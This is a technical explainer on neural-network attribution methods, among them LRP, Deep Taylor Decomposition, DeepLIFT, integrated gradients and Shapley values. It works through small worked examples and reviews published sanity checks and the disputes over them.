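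In the lower convolutional layers, each unit responds to a small patch of the layer below. Because many of these layers are stacked, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel counted for or against the decision. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and the gamma and alpha-beta rules do this because they favour positive contributions.

These two rules assume that a unit's inputs are never negative. This is true of ReLU outputs but not always of the network's input, so the first layer needs a different rule. For pixels, LRP often uses the zB rule, which compares each pixel with the value that would lower the unit's weighted sum most. That is the darkest possible value if the weight is positive and the brightest if it is negative. A black pixel can therefore get a positive score if the unit responds to darkness, which it could not get with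 a black reference image.

Other layers need their own treatment:

- Max-pooling: all the relevance goes to the input with the largest value.
- Average pooling: this is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the usual rules apply.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales values during training: the software merges it with a neighbouring layer before running LRP.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a typical application. It uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers to explain how a network classified images of tissue.

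Much of this advice comes from experience with particular networks. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, because this leaves no settings to choose. They report that this rule tends to highlight too much on typical image classifiers, but that it worked very well on a network that answers questions about pictures. The epsilon rule worked well on a network that classifies text.

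### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues described the existing choice of LRP rules as mostly heuristic and lacking a strong theoretical justification. They proposed Deep Taylor Decomposition to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, which also underlies the gradient map.

The Taylor expansion starts from a root point, an input r at which the network's output is 0. The score of feature i is the derivative at r multiplied by the difference xi − ri. For a detector of buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred. The two pictures then differ only in the building, so the surroundings get no relevance.

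For a whole network, such a point is hard to find. The search takes many evaluations and may fail, and it may also end at a picture that looks the same as the original to a person. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore does a separate expansion for every unit, which is much easier. It assumes that a unit's relevance is proportional to its output:

Rj = cj · max(0, x1·w1j + … + xn·wnj + bj)

where cj is treated as a constant. The root points are the inputs at which the weighted sum plus the bias is exactly 0, so that the ReLU is about to switch on. There are infinitely many, and they form a plane. To pick one, start at the actual inputs and move in a straight line, changing each input in proportion to a number vi, until you reach the plane. The resulting scores are

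Ri←j = vi·wij / (v1·w1j + … + vn·wnj) · Rj

Different directions v lead to different LRP rules. The table shows them for the unit with inputs (2, 1, 1) and weights (2, −3, 1).

| Direction of movement | Root point | Scores | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs in proportion | (0, 0, 0) | 4, −3, 1 | basic |
| The same, twice as fast for positive weights | (0.86, 0.71, 0.43) | 2.29, −0.86, 0.57 | gamma, γ = 1 |
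| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (1.2, 1, 0.6) | 1.6, 0, 0.4 | alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 |
| Towards the least favourable pixel values, if pixels range from 0 to 2 | (1.5, 1.25, 0.75) | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | zB |
| Shortest way to the plane (v = w) | (1.71, 1.43, 0.86) | 0.57, 1.29, 0.14 | w² |

The second input gets the lowest score from the basic rule and the highest from the w² rule, which is meant for first layers whose inputs can take any value. Because this input has the largest absolute weight, increasing it is the quickest way to switch the unit off. The w² rule counts the input not being larger as a reason for the unit's output.

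Montavon and colleagues chose among these directions mainly by which inputs are possible. For example, a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the root point for a hidden layer should not contain negative values. Samek and colleagues say a root point should also be close to the actual input. The basic rule's root point is at zero, far from any real data, which they see as one cause of the rule's noisy maps.

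Montavon and colleagues tested Deep Taylor Decomposition on a network that should output 100 if a picture contains a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. A second, irrelevant digit was always present. The sum of the relevance scores differed from the output by 0.0 on average, compared with 24.5 for an ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network. But the rules they used conserve relevance by construction, so this result does not show that the right pixels received it.

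### Objections to the derivation

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that the theory doesn't justify the rules. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. The standard rules also include no check that the root point is in the same region as the input.

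Sixt and Landgraf tested whether this matters by calculating the root points for 1,000 inputs to a network with three layers of ten units and random weights. Each of the four rules they tried placed some root points in the wrong region. Some root points left the network's output unchanged, so they can't explain that output. The experiment refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect it to be worse in deeper networks, where the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

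The AND network shows a related problem. Montavon and colleagues derived their rules for units without positive biases, so that the all-zero input is a root point. The AND network meets this condition and outputs 0 at (0, 0). But its ReLU is off there, so the gradient is 0. An expansion at that point therefore gives both features a score of zero, and the scores account for none of the output of 1. Sixt and Landgraf give the same kind of counterexample.

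Their main objection is that the theory leaves the choice of root points too open. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the scores are the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point, so the method depends on the same noisy gradient it was supposed to improve on. If they move with the input, the scores also depend on how the root points move. The theory doesn't limit this movement, so a suitable choice of movement can justify any scores. Shapley values, by contrast, follow uniquely from their axioms once the characteristic function is fixed.

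Samek and colleagues had already defended the derivation's assumption that cj is constant. They argue that cj depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. This makes the approximation plausible for small changes, but it doesn't restrict the choice of root points.

LRP doesn't have to depend on this derivation, however. Samek and colleagues also suggest trying various rules and settings and keeping those that do best on an objective test, if the task has one. A rule with a weak theoretical basis could still find the right pixels. But probably not all rules do, since some produce nearly the same map after the weights of the last layers are randomised. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses this problem.

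### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, explains a difference instead of an output. It runs the network on both the actual input and a reference input, and records how much every unit changes between the two runs. These changes, written Δ, take the place of infinitesimal ones:

1. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its change, wij·Δxi. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and never gets any relevance.
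2. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio Δoutput/Δinput. If the input has hardly changed, it uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.
3. The backward pass multiplies these weights and ratios along each path and adds up the paths, exactly as the chain rule does with derivatives. The result for each feature, multiplied by the feature's change, is its score.

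DeepLIFT satisfies completeness, and its scores don't jump suddenly. For y = max(0, x − 10) with a reference value of 0, gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 0.01 at x = 10.01. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the rule is equivalent to applying integrated gradients to each layer separately, so it uses an average slope instead of the slope at one point.

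*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls the reference input the only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear units. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image because the background is black. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies. They advise choosing the reference based on what one wants to measure differences against.

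The Rescale rule can still give misleading results. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, computed as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). At (3, 2), with reference input (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The first feature contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second gets the full output of 2, even though setting either feature to 0 would make the output 0 and each feature has a Shapley value of 1.

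The alternative RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative changes that reach a ReLU. It averages the effect of adding the positive part before the negative part and the effect of adding it after. This resembles a Shapley value with two players, and in the example it also assigns 1 to each feature.

### The two networks

The OR network computes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant outside the ReLU. Basic LRP treats this constant as a bias, which absorbs all the relevance. The ReLU therefore has none to pass back, and both features score 0.

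In the AND network, the ReLU outputs 1 and gets a relevance of 1. Its weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, with 1 from each feature and −1 from the bias, so basic LRP gives each feature a relevance of 1 and the bias −1. In both networks, the scores equal gradient times input.

DeepLIFT with reference input (0, 0) gives different scores. In the OR network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is 0.5. The weights from each feature to the ReLU and from the ReLU to the output are both −1, so each feature scores (−1)·0.5·(−1)·1 = 0.5. In the AND network, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio and each feature's score are again 0.5.

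| Method | Score per feature, OR | Score per feature, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 1 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two methods from the same family can therefore disagree about a network with a single ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues use the OR network to show that DeepLIFT can assign relevance where the gradient is zero. But, like Shapley values with reference value 0, DeepLIFT doesn't distinguish OR from AND. Basic LRP distinguishes them, but only because it gives the OR network's features no relevance.

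The disagreement comes from the biases. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* states that the Rescale rule with a zero reference gives the same scores as basic LRP if the nonlinear units output 0 for an input of 0, as ReLUs do. The table shows that the network must also have no biases. Bach and colleagues mention the option of redistributing a bias's relevance among the unit's inputs. If we split it equally at every unit in the two networks, the features share the whole output, and each gets 0.5, as in DeepLIFT.

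### Speed and judgement

The main advantage of these methods is speed. LRP takes about as long as one backward pass, and Samek and colleagues report that GPU software can produce hundreds of explanations per second. DeepLIFT also has to run the network on the reference input, but it can reuse the result for other inputs.

Unlike LIME, however, these methods need access to the weights and activations, which rules out models that are available only through an online service.

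These methods also need a rule designed for each type of layer. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design for text and time series, multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it gets through. The rules for weighted sums don't apply to this product. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, or dividing it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues found that giving it all to the signal clearly worked best in standard LSTMs, though other rules can do better in modified ones. Attention layers in language models need further rules.

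Even for familiar layers, the user has many rules to choose from. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a guide to an LRP software package, lists rules that favour positive weights, rules for pixels and a rule that divides relevance equally. It also includes guided backpropagation as a rule for ReLUs. Sixt and Landgraf see no principled way to choose, and quote advice from LRP's developers to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". A user who follows this advice could choose the rule whose maps look most convincing, even if another rule describes the network better.

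## Do backpropagated scores depend on the whole network?

A map can look convincing even if the method that produced it ignores much of the network. Researchers check for this by destroying the weights behind a decision, because a map that explains the decision should then change.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then did the same to each layer below in turn until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

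They compared each new map with the original in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores their signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch and is 1 for identical maps
- the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

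All four measures were close to 0 when they compared gradient maps with random noise.

Gradient maps changed a great deal as the weights became random, and so did the maps of Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

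The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, and the measures that ignore signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by noise still resembles the image.

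Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit. To show how little a plausible map proves, they ran an edge detector, which uses no network, on the same photographs. Its output looked very similar to some of the relevance maps.

One of their results needs correcting because, as *When Explanations Lie* reports, a bug in their code kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, the maps depend on the early layers but still don't change when only the last layer is randomised.

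### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the input image in a network with one convolutional layer, many filters and random weights, whichever class is being explained.

A small example shows why. The input is (1, 0), and the network has eight ReLUs without biases, with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair of weights occurs twice, once in a unit that raises the output and once in a unit that lowers it by the same amount. The input activates only the units whose first weight is 1.

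- The gradient adds the weights of the active units that raise the output and subtracts those of the active units that lower it. Everything cancels, and the map is (0, 0).
- Guided backpropagation drops the units that lower the output. It adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) and gets (2, 0), which is the input doubled.
- Deconvolution also drops the units that lower the output, but it keeps the inactive ones. The four pairs of weights add up to (0, 0).

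A second output that reversed the effect of every unit would get the same guided backpropagation map, (2, 0). In a network with random weights, the sums that cancel to exactly zero here would leave noise. Nie and colleagues proved that the gradient and deconvolution both produce noise in such networks.

Deconvolution starts to reconstruct the image once the network has max-pooling. A max-pooling layer sends the signal back only to the largest value in each group. That value usually comes from an active ReLU, so deconvolution leaves out most of the inactive units too. The match is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in deconvolution's maps.

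Convolution also helps because each filter only has to reproduce a small patch. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer reconstruction than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial. The early filters respond to patterns such as edges, so the map omits plain patches. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and randomised the fully connected layers above them, guided backpropagation's map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution did not.

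Nie and colleagues acknowledge that Leon Sixt, the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, found an error in the proof of their reconstruction theorem. However, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a more general theorem under weaker assumptions, again for a random network with one hidden layer. The new theorem also covers Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

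### How scores blend on the way back

*When Explanations Lie* gives a different explanation for the LRP rules. Passing relevance back through one layer multiplies a list of scores by a matrix whose entries are the shares that each unit passes back to its inputs. With α = 1 and β = 0, no share is negative. Multiplying many such matrices usually gives something close to a rank-one matrix, which turns every list of scores into a multiple of the same list.

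Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 1/3 to the other:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| To unit 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If we explain the first output, the scores start as (1, 0). After one layer they are (0.667, 0.333), after two (0.556, 0.444), and after five about (0.502, 0.498). If we explain the second output, they start as (0, 1) and end as about (0.498, 0.502). Each layer divides the difference between the two scores by three, so five layers reduce it from 1 to about 0.004, and the heatmaps for the two outputs look the same.

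The total relevance still depends on the output, but software usually rescales a map before displaying it. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this rescaling removes the map's last remaining dependence on the later layers.

The theorem has exceptions. For example, the scores would never mix if each unit passed all its relevance straight down. Convolutional layers blend scores more slowly than fully connected layers because they mix them only between neighbouring positions. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so *When Explanations Lie* measures how much scores blend in real networks. The experiment sends two random lists of scores back from the same layer and compares their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same. In the two-unit example, the similarity is already 0.99997 after five layers.

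On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a residual network, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods with modified rules, including guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP with α = 1 or 2. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and basic LRP. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 blended less on VGG-16, and larger values prevented the blending but made the maps noisy.

A second experiment used 200 photographs to compare each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that blend scores and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. LRP with α = 1 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture, so its map couldn't explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

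Basic LRP's scores depend on the whole network because the method is essentially gradient times input. DeepLIFT's scores do too, because its rule for weighted sums lets positive and negative relevance mix. Removing this mixing made its scores lose that dependence. Negative shares alone don't prevent the problem, since LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 has them and is still affected. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as SmoothGrad, have no modified rule to cause the problem, and neither do LIME and SHAP, which only run the network.

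The usual advice to mix LRP rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule below them, randomising the top layers of VGG-16 did change the maps, but it mainly changed the brightness of whole regions and left the details within them the same. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture didn't solve the problem.

The fault could go unnoticed because most pictures in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, and a map that highlights that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. In some applications the fault may be harmless. *When Explanations Lie* gives the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features are enough to recognise the disease and the rest of the scan contains no competing evidence.

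### Objections to the test

The developers of LRP objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring patches of photographs and measured how much the output fell. On this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

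They suggest two reasons for the conflict. One is that noisy maps do well when the test compares them by SSIM. A method that returned new random noise for every network would get a nearly perfect result, because two unrelated noise maps have an SSIM close to 0. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy too, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a correct map should give it zero before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of units are the same size, but one has activations ten times as large, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the larger activations contribute a positive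 amount, the smaller ones make the total negative only about 3% of the time.

In residual networks, skip connections carry a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. LRP's map barely changed, and they argue this was correct because the output had not changed much either.

Other critics had already questioned parts of the original results. Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes the test if one compares signed scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the choice of tasks confounded the results, so a method could fail because of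 the task rather than because it ignores the weights.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They would keep the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input to suppress noise in the scores. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that the original lower layers can't preserve the old pattern.

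The averaging made gradient maps look less sensitive to the weights, as Binder and colleagues had predicted, and barely affected guided backpropagation or LRP with α = 1. But it narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. The rest can't be due to the order of randomisation, because both sets of figures come from bottom-up tests.

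The second version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the entropy of the scores rises. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over their range, and Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative map with higher entropy. This version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel, but it ignores where the scores are, so completely rearranging a map's pixels would not change its entropy.

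The objections undermine the use of SSIM to rank methods, and the impression that integrated gradients ignores the weights. They don't explain why some methods give nearly the same map for two classes. That comparison doesn't alter the trained network, and noise in other methods can't raise a method's SSIM to 1. The evidence that guided backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 lose most of the information about the later layers is therefore still strong. Arras and colleagues argued in 2022 that Deep Taylor Decomposition doesn't have this problem. Sixt and Landgraf re-examined that study and took it mainly as a sign of how hard it is to judge explanations by experiment.

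Methods that lose this information can still find relevant pixels. Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these methods' maps as showing which part of the input the network uses, rather than as scores for a particular decision. That would explain why covering the highlighted regions lowers the output even though the map hardly depends on the class. This reading also fits guided backpropagation's good result in Connect Four.

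Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer from the top down and compares absolute scores, as Adebayo and colleagues did, although both choices have been criticised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of relevance methods, still describes failing such checks as the typical fault of modified backpropagation rules, and gives guided backpropagation as its example. For a user with a single trained classifier, comparing the maps for two classes is simpler and doesn't require randomising the network's weights.

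## When do the three families give the same scores?

In ReLU networks, basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, although the two belong to different families. Several other methods with very different procedures are also equivalent, some only under certain conditions.

### Linear models

Most methods agree on a linear model. Take f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b, with a reference input of zero:

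- Gradient times input: the derivative for feature i is wi, so the score is wi·xi.
- Occlusion: setting feature i to 0 lowers the output by wi·xi.
- Shapley values: the drop is the same whichever other features are missing, so its average over all orders is also wi·xi.
- Basic LRP: the output has relevance f(x), and feature i gets the fraction wi·xi/f(x) of it, which is wi·xi.

In the investment example, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, LIME, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give $105,000 for x1 and $10,000 for x2. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give 1.05 and 10 because they don't multiply by the input.

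*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reports the same split on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The paper argues that an explanation of a linear model should recover its weights, and it recommends methods that do so for continuous data. The weights suit a user who wants to know how the model works, but a user who wants to know which investment earned the money needs the products of weights and inputs.

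Even for a linear model, the scores depend on the reference input. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent and missing values are filled in from the data, the Shapley value is wi times the difference between xi and its average. Suppose the average investor put $120,000 into the first investment and $500 into the second. The scores are then −$21,000 and $5,000, so the investment that supplied most of the money has a negative score.

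The LRP rules that favour positive contributions can disagree with the other contribution methods even in a linear model. With α = 1 and β = 0, a feature with a negative contribution scores 0. The other methods can disagree with each other only if they use different references or the network is nonlinear.

### Why basic LRP equals gradient times input

The proof works down from the output. Suppose the relevance of every unit j in some layer is its output aj times gj, the derivative of f with respect to aj. This holds at the top, where the relevance is f(x) and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. The basic rule then gives unit i in the layer below

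Ri = Σ (ai·wij / zj) · aj·gj

where zj is the weighted sum of unit j, including its bias. If the ReLU is on, aj equals zj and the two cancel. If it is off, aj is 0 and the term disappears. This leaves ai times the sum of wij·gj over the active units, and by the chain rule that sum is the derivative of f with respect to ai. The relation therefore holds in the next layer too, and eventually for the input features.

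The cancellation requires ReLUs, because the ratio aj/zj is not the slope of a smooth unit such as a sigmoid. The epsilon rule also makes the scores differ unless ε is very small.

Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. In a network with biases, such as the OR network, there may be no input that produces those activations.

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) find a looser similarity among basic LRP, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero reference, which all multiply an activation by some measure of the model's response to it. Shapley values don't have this form.

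### Regression on masks and on noise

LIME and KernelSHAP run the same regression with different weights for the masks. KernelSHAP belongs to both the local linearisation and partial input families, since it fits a linear function whose coefficients are Shapley values. LIME is also hard to classify. Wäldchen and colleagues list it under local linearisation, but the images with masked superpixels that it uses are partial inputs.

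On the two small networks, LIME with equal weights gives each feature 0.5, the same as the Shapley values with reference value 0. The scores match only because there are two features. If the output is 1 only when three features are all present, LIME with equal weights gives each feature 1/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3.

The weights can change the sign of a relevance score. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 each. LIME with kernel width h = 1 gives −0.85 each, because it puts more weight on the comparison with a patient who has only one symptom. Occlusion makes only that comparison and gives −3 each.

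Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score between the symptoms, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME. This is weak evidence for Shapley values, because people asked to divide a number naturally choose parts that add up to it.

If LIME adds noise to the features instead of masking them, it is equivalent to SmoothGrad. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) calls this version C-LIME. It adds the same Gaussian noise as SmoothGrad, runs the network and fits a linear function to the outputs, without distance weights or feature selection. With independent noise of variance σ², the coefficient of feature i is the covariance between the output and that feature, divided by σ². Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, states that this coefficient equals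 the average derivative, which is the SmoothGrad score. With σ = 0.5, C-LIME's scores therefore also approach 0.079 for OR and 0.921 for AND as the number of samples grows.

C-LIME needs only the network's outputs, but it needs more samples than SmoothGrad, which converged faster in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. They also proved that moving the input by a distance r changes either method's scores by at most r·G/(2σ), where G is the length of the steepest gradient. The proof doesn't cover LIME with superpixels or bins.

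### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. With input x and reference input r, the score of feature i is

(xi − ri) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (r + t·(x − r)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to x. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate it. The scores are complete because integrating the derivative along a path gives the total change in the output.

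Wäldchen and colleagues don't assign integrated gradients to any of the three families. The method uses the ordinary chain rule, as a gradient map does, but it measures contributions relative to a reference that may be far from the input.

For the two small networks, the path runs through the points (t, t). The input to the OR network's ReLU is 1 − 2t, so the ReLU is on for the first half of the path, where both derivatives of the output are 1, and off for the second half, where they are 0. Each derivative averages 0.5 over the path, which is also each feature's score. In the AND network, the derivatives are 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so each feature again gets 0.5. Along this path, the networks differ only in the order of the two halves, which doesn't affect the average.

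Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP because these methods can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, another way to write the OR network is

y = x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gives each feature 0.5 in this version but 0 in the original. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 in both versions, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

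*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the integral in integrated gradients is not always well defined for ReLU networks. For example, the smaller of two numbers can be written as x1 − max(0, x1 − x2). The straight path from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) lies entirely on a kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. Software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, which gives the scores (1, 0). Swapping x1 and x2 in the formula gives the same function but changes the scores to (0, 1).

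### Shapley values as averages over paths

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the reference to the input. Changing the features one at a time instead gives d! paths, one for each order of the d features. Averaging the scores over all these paths gives the Shapley values for a fixed reference input, so the two methods differ only in the paths they use. Economists had already used both to share costs, and they call the straight-path version the Aumann–Shapley method.

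A theorem by Friedman explains why so many methods have this form. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states that every method that is complete and linear, gives zero to unused features and depends only on the function is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Among single paths, only the straight one always gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep all the remaining properties.

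Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) to show how much the path can matter. On the straight path from (0, 0), x1 is always smaller, so only x1 affects the output, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). If the features change one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the second one changes, so each feature gets all the credit in one of the two orders. The Shapley values average over both orders, which gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

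### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with KernelSHAP, uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate Shapley values:

1. Divide the network into simple components, such as weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, whose Shapley values are easy to compute.
2. Divide each of these Shapley values by the change in the corresponding input. The result is a multiplier, which takes the place of a derivative.
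3. Combine the multipliers with the chain rule, and multiply the result for each feature by the feature's difference from its average.

A ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is the entire change in the output. This makes DeepSHAP's multiplier the same ratio as in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. With reference (0, 0), DeepSHAP therefore gives each feature 0.5 on both small networks, as DeepLIFT does.

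Gradient times input and Shapley values differ at components with several inputs. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, three men score 5, 4 and 0 and win $5, the highest of their scores. Gradient times input gives the whole $5 to the first man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because either of the first two men could have won $4 alone, so they split it equally, and only the first could add the last dollar. DeepSHAP uses Shapley values at max-pooling layers, whereas LRP passes all the relevance to the largest input.

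Even when the scores for each component are correct, combining them with the chain rule can divide the total wrongly between the features. For x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) at (3, 2), DeepSHAP gives the same scores as the Rescale rule, (0, 2), but the exact Shapley values are (1, 1).

### Explanations as local approximations

Han and colleagues describe eight methods as ways of fitting a linear function to the network. The methods differ in where they compare the two functions and how they measure the mismatch.

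| Method | Inputs used for the comparison | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | very close to the input | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | input, very slightly faded | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | input, faded by a random amount | slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | input with features masked | outputs |

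SmoothGrad fits this description because the average of a set of gradients is the list of weights with the smallest average squared distance from those gradients. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit, so the theory leaves out much of the backpropagation family.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. There is always a neighbourhood where an explanation's worst error is at least D, however well it fits in another. For the AND network with features between 0 and 1, D is 0.25 if we measure the error as the absolute difference in output. The tangent at (1, 1) is x1 + x2 − 1, which is exact near (1, 1) but wrong by 1 at (0, 0). LIME with equal weights is wrong by 0.25 at (1, 1) and by no more than that anywhere else.

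The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of D, since a function that no line fits everywhere must differ from each line somewhere. It doesn't establish whether the error occurs at inputs that anyone cares about. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and conjectures that a function has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

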